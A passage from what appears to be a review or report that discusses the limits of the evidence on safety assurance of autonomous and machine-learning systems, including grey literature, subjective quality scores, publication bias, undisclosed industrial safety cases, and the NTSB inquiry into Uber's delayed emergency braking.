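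Silva Neto and colleagues excluded preprints to protect quality. Limiting a review to peer-reviewed papers also excludes EASA's concept papers and Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are central to how developers and regulators now work. In the 2026 review of monitoring, 57 of the 94 sources (60.6%) were grey literature, which is material published outside academic channels, such as company websites. Grey literature made up the majority in every year from 2023. A search limited to academic work would have missed these sources and might have dated the field's growth too late.

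**Quality scores.** One team judged 144 papers to be highly relevant. The first author led the work and discussed the results with other researchers, but another team might have chosen differently. The average score rose from 1.0 in 2015 to 3.43 in 2022. The quality of research may have improved, or papers may have become more useful for answering the review's questions, since the scale measured both. In years with four papers or fewer, one good paper could raise the average considerably.

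The papers' results also deserve caution. Silva Neto and colleagues found that researchers who tested their own methods typically reported success, often in simulation. Because researchers have less reason to publish failures, a count of successful studies is weak evidence of how often a method works.

**Industrial practice.** Companies do much of their assurance work in private. Sivakumar notes that researchers can rarely obtain complete safety cases, partly because the documents may reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers. Safety cases can also be very long. The one for an air traffic control system has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. SMIRK's developers published their complete safety case, but the system exists only in a simulator.

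Details about real products often become public because a regulator, a court or an accident forces their disclosure. Uber's decision to delay emergency braking by one second is known in detail because the NTSB investigated a death. If a company made a similar mistake and corrected it before anyone was hurt, it would probably not appear in the literature.
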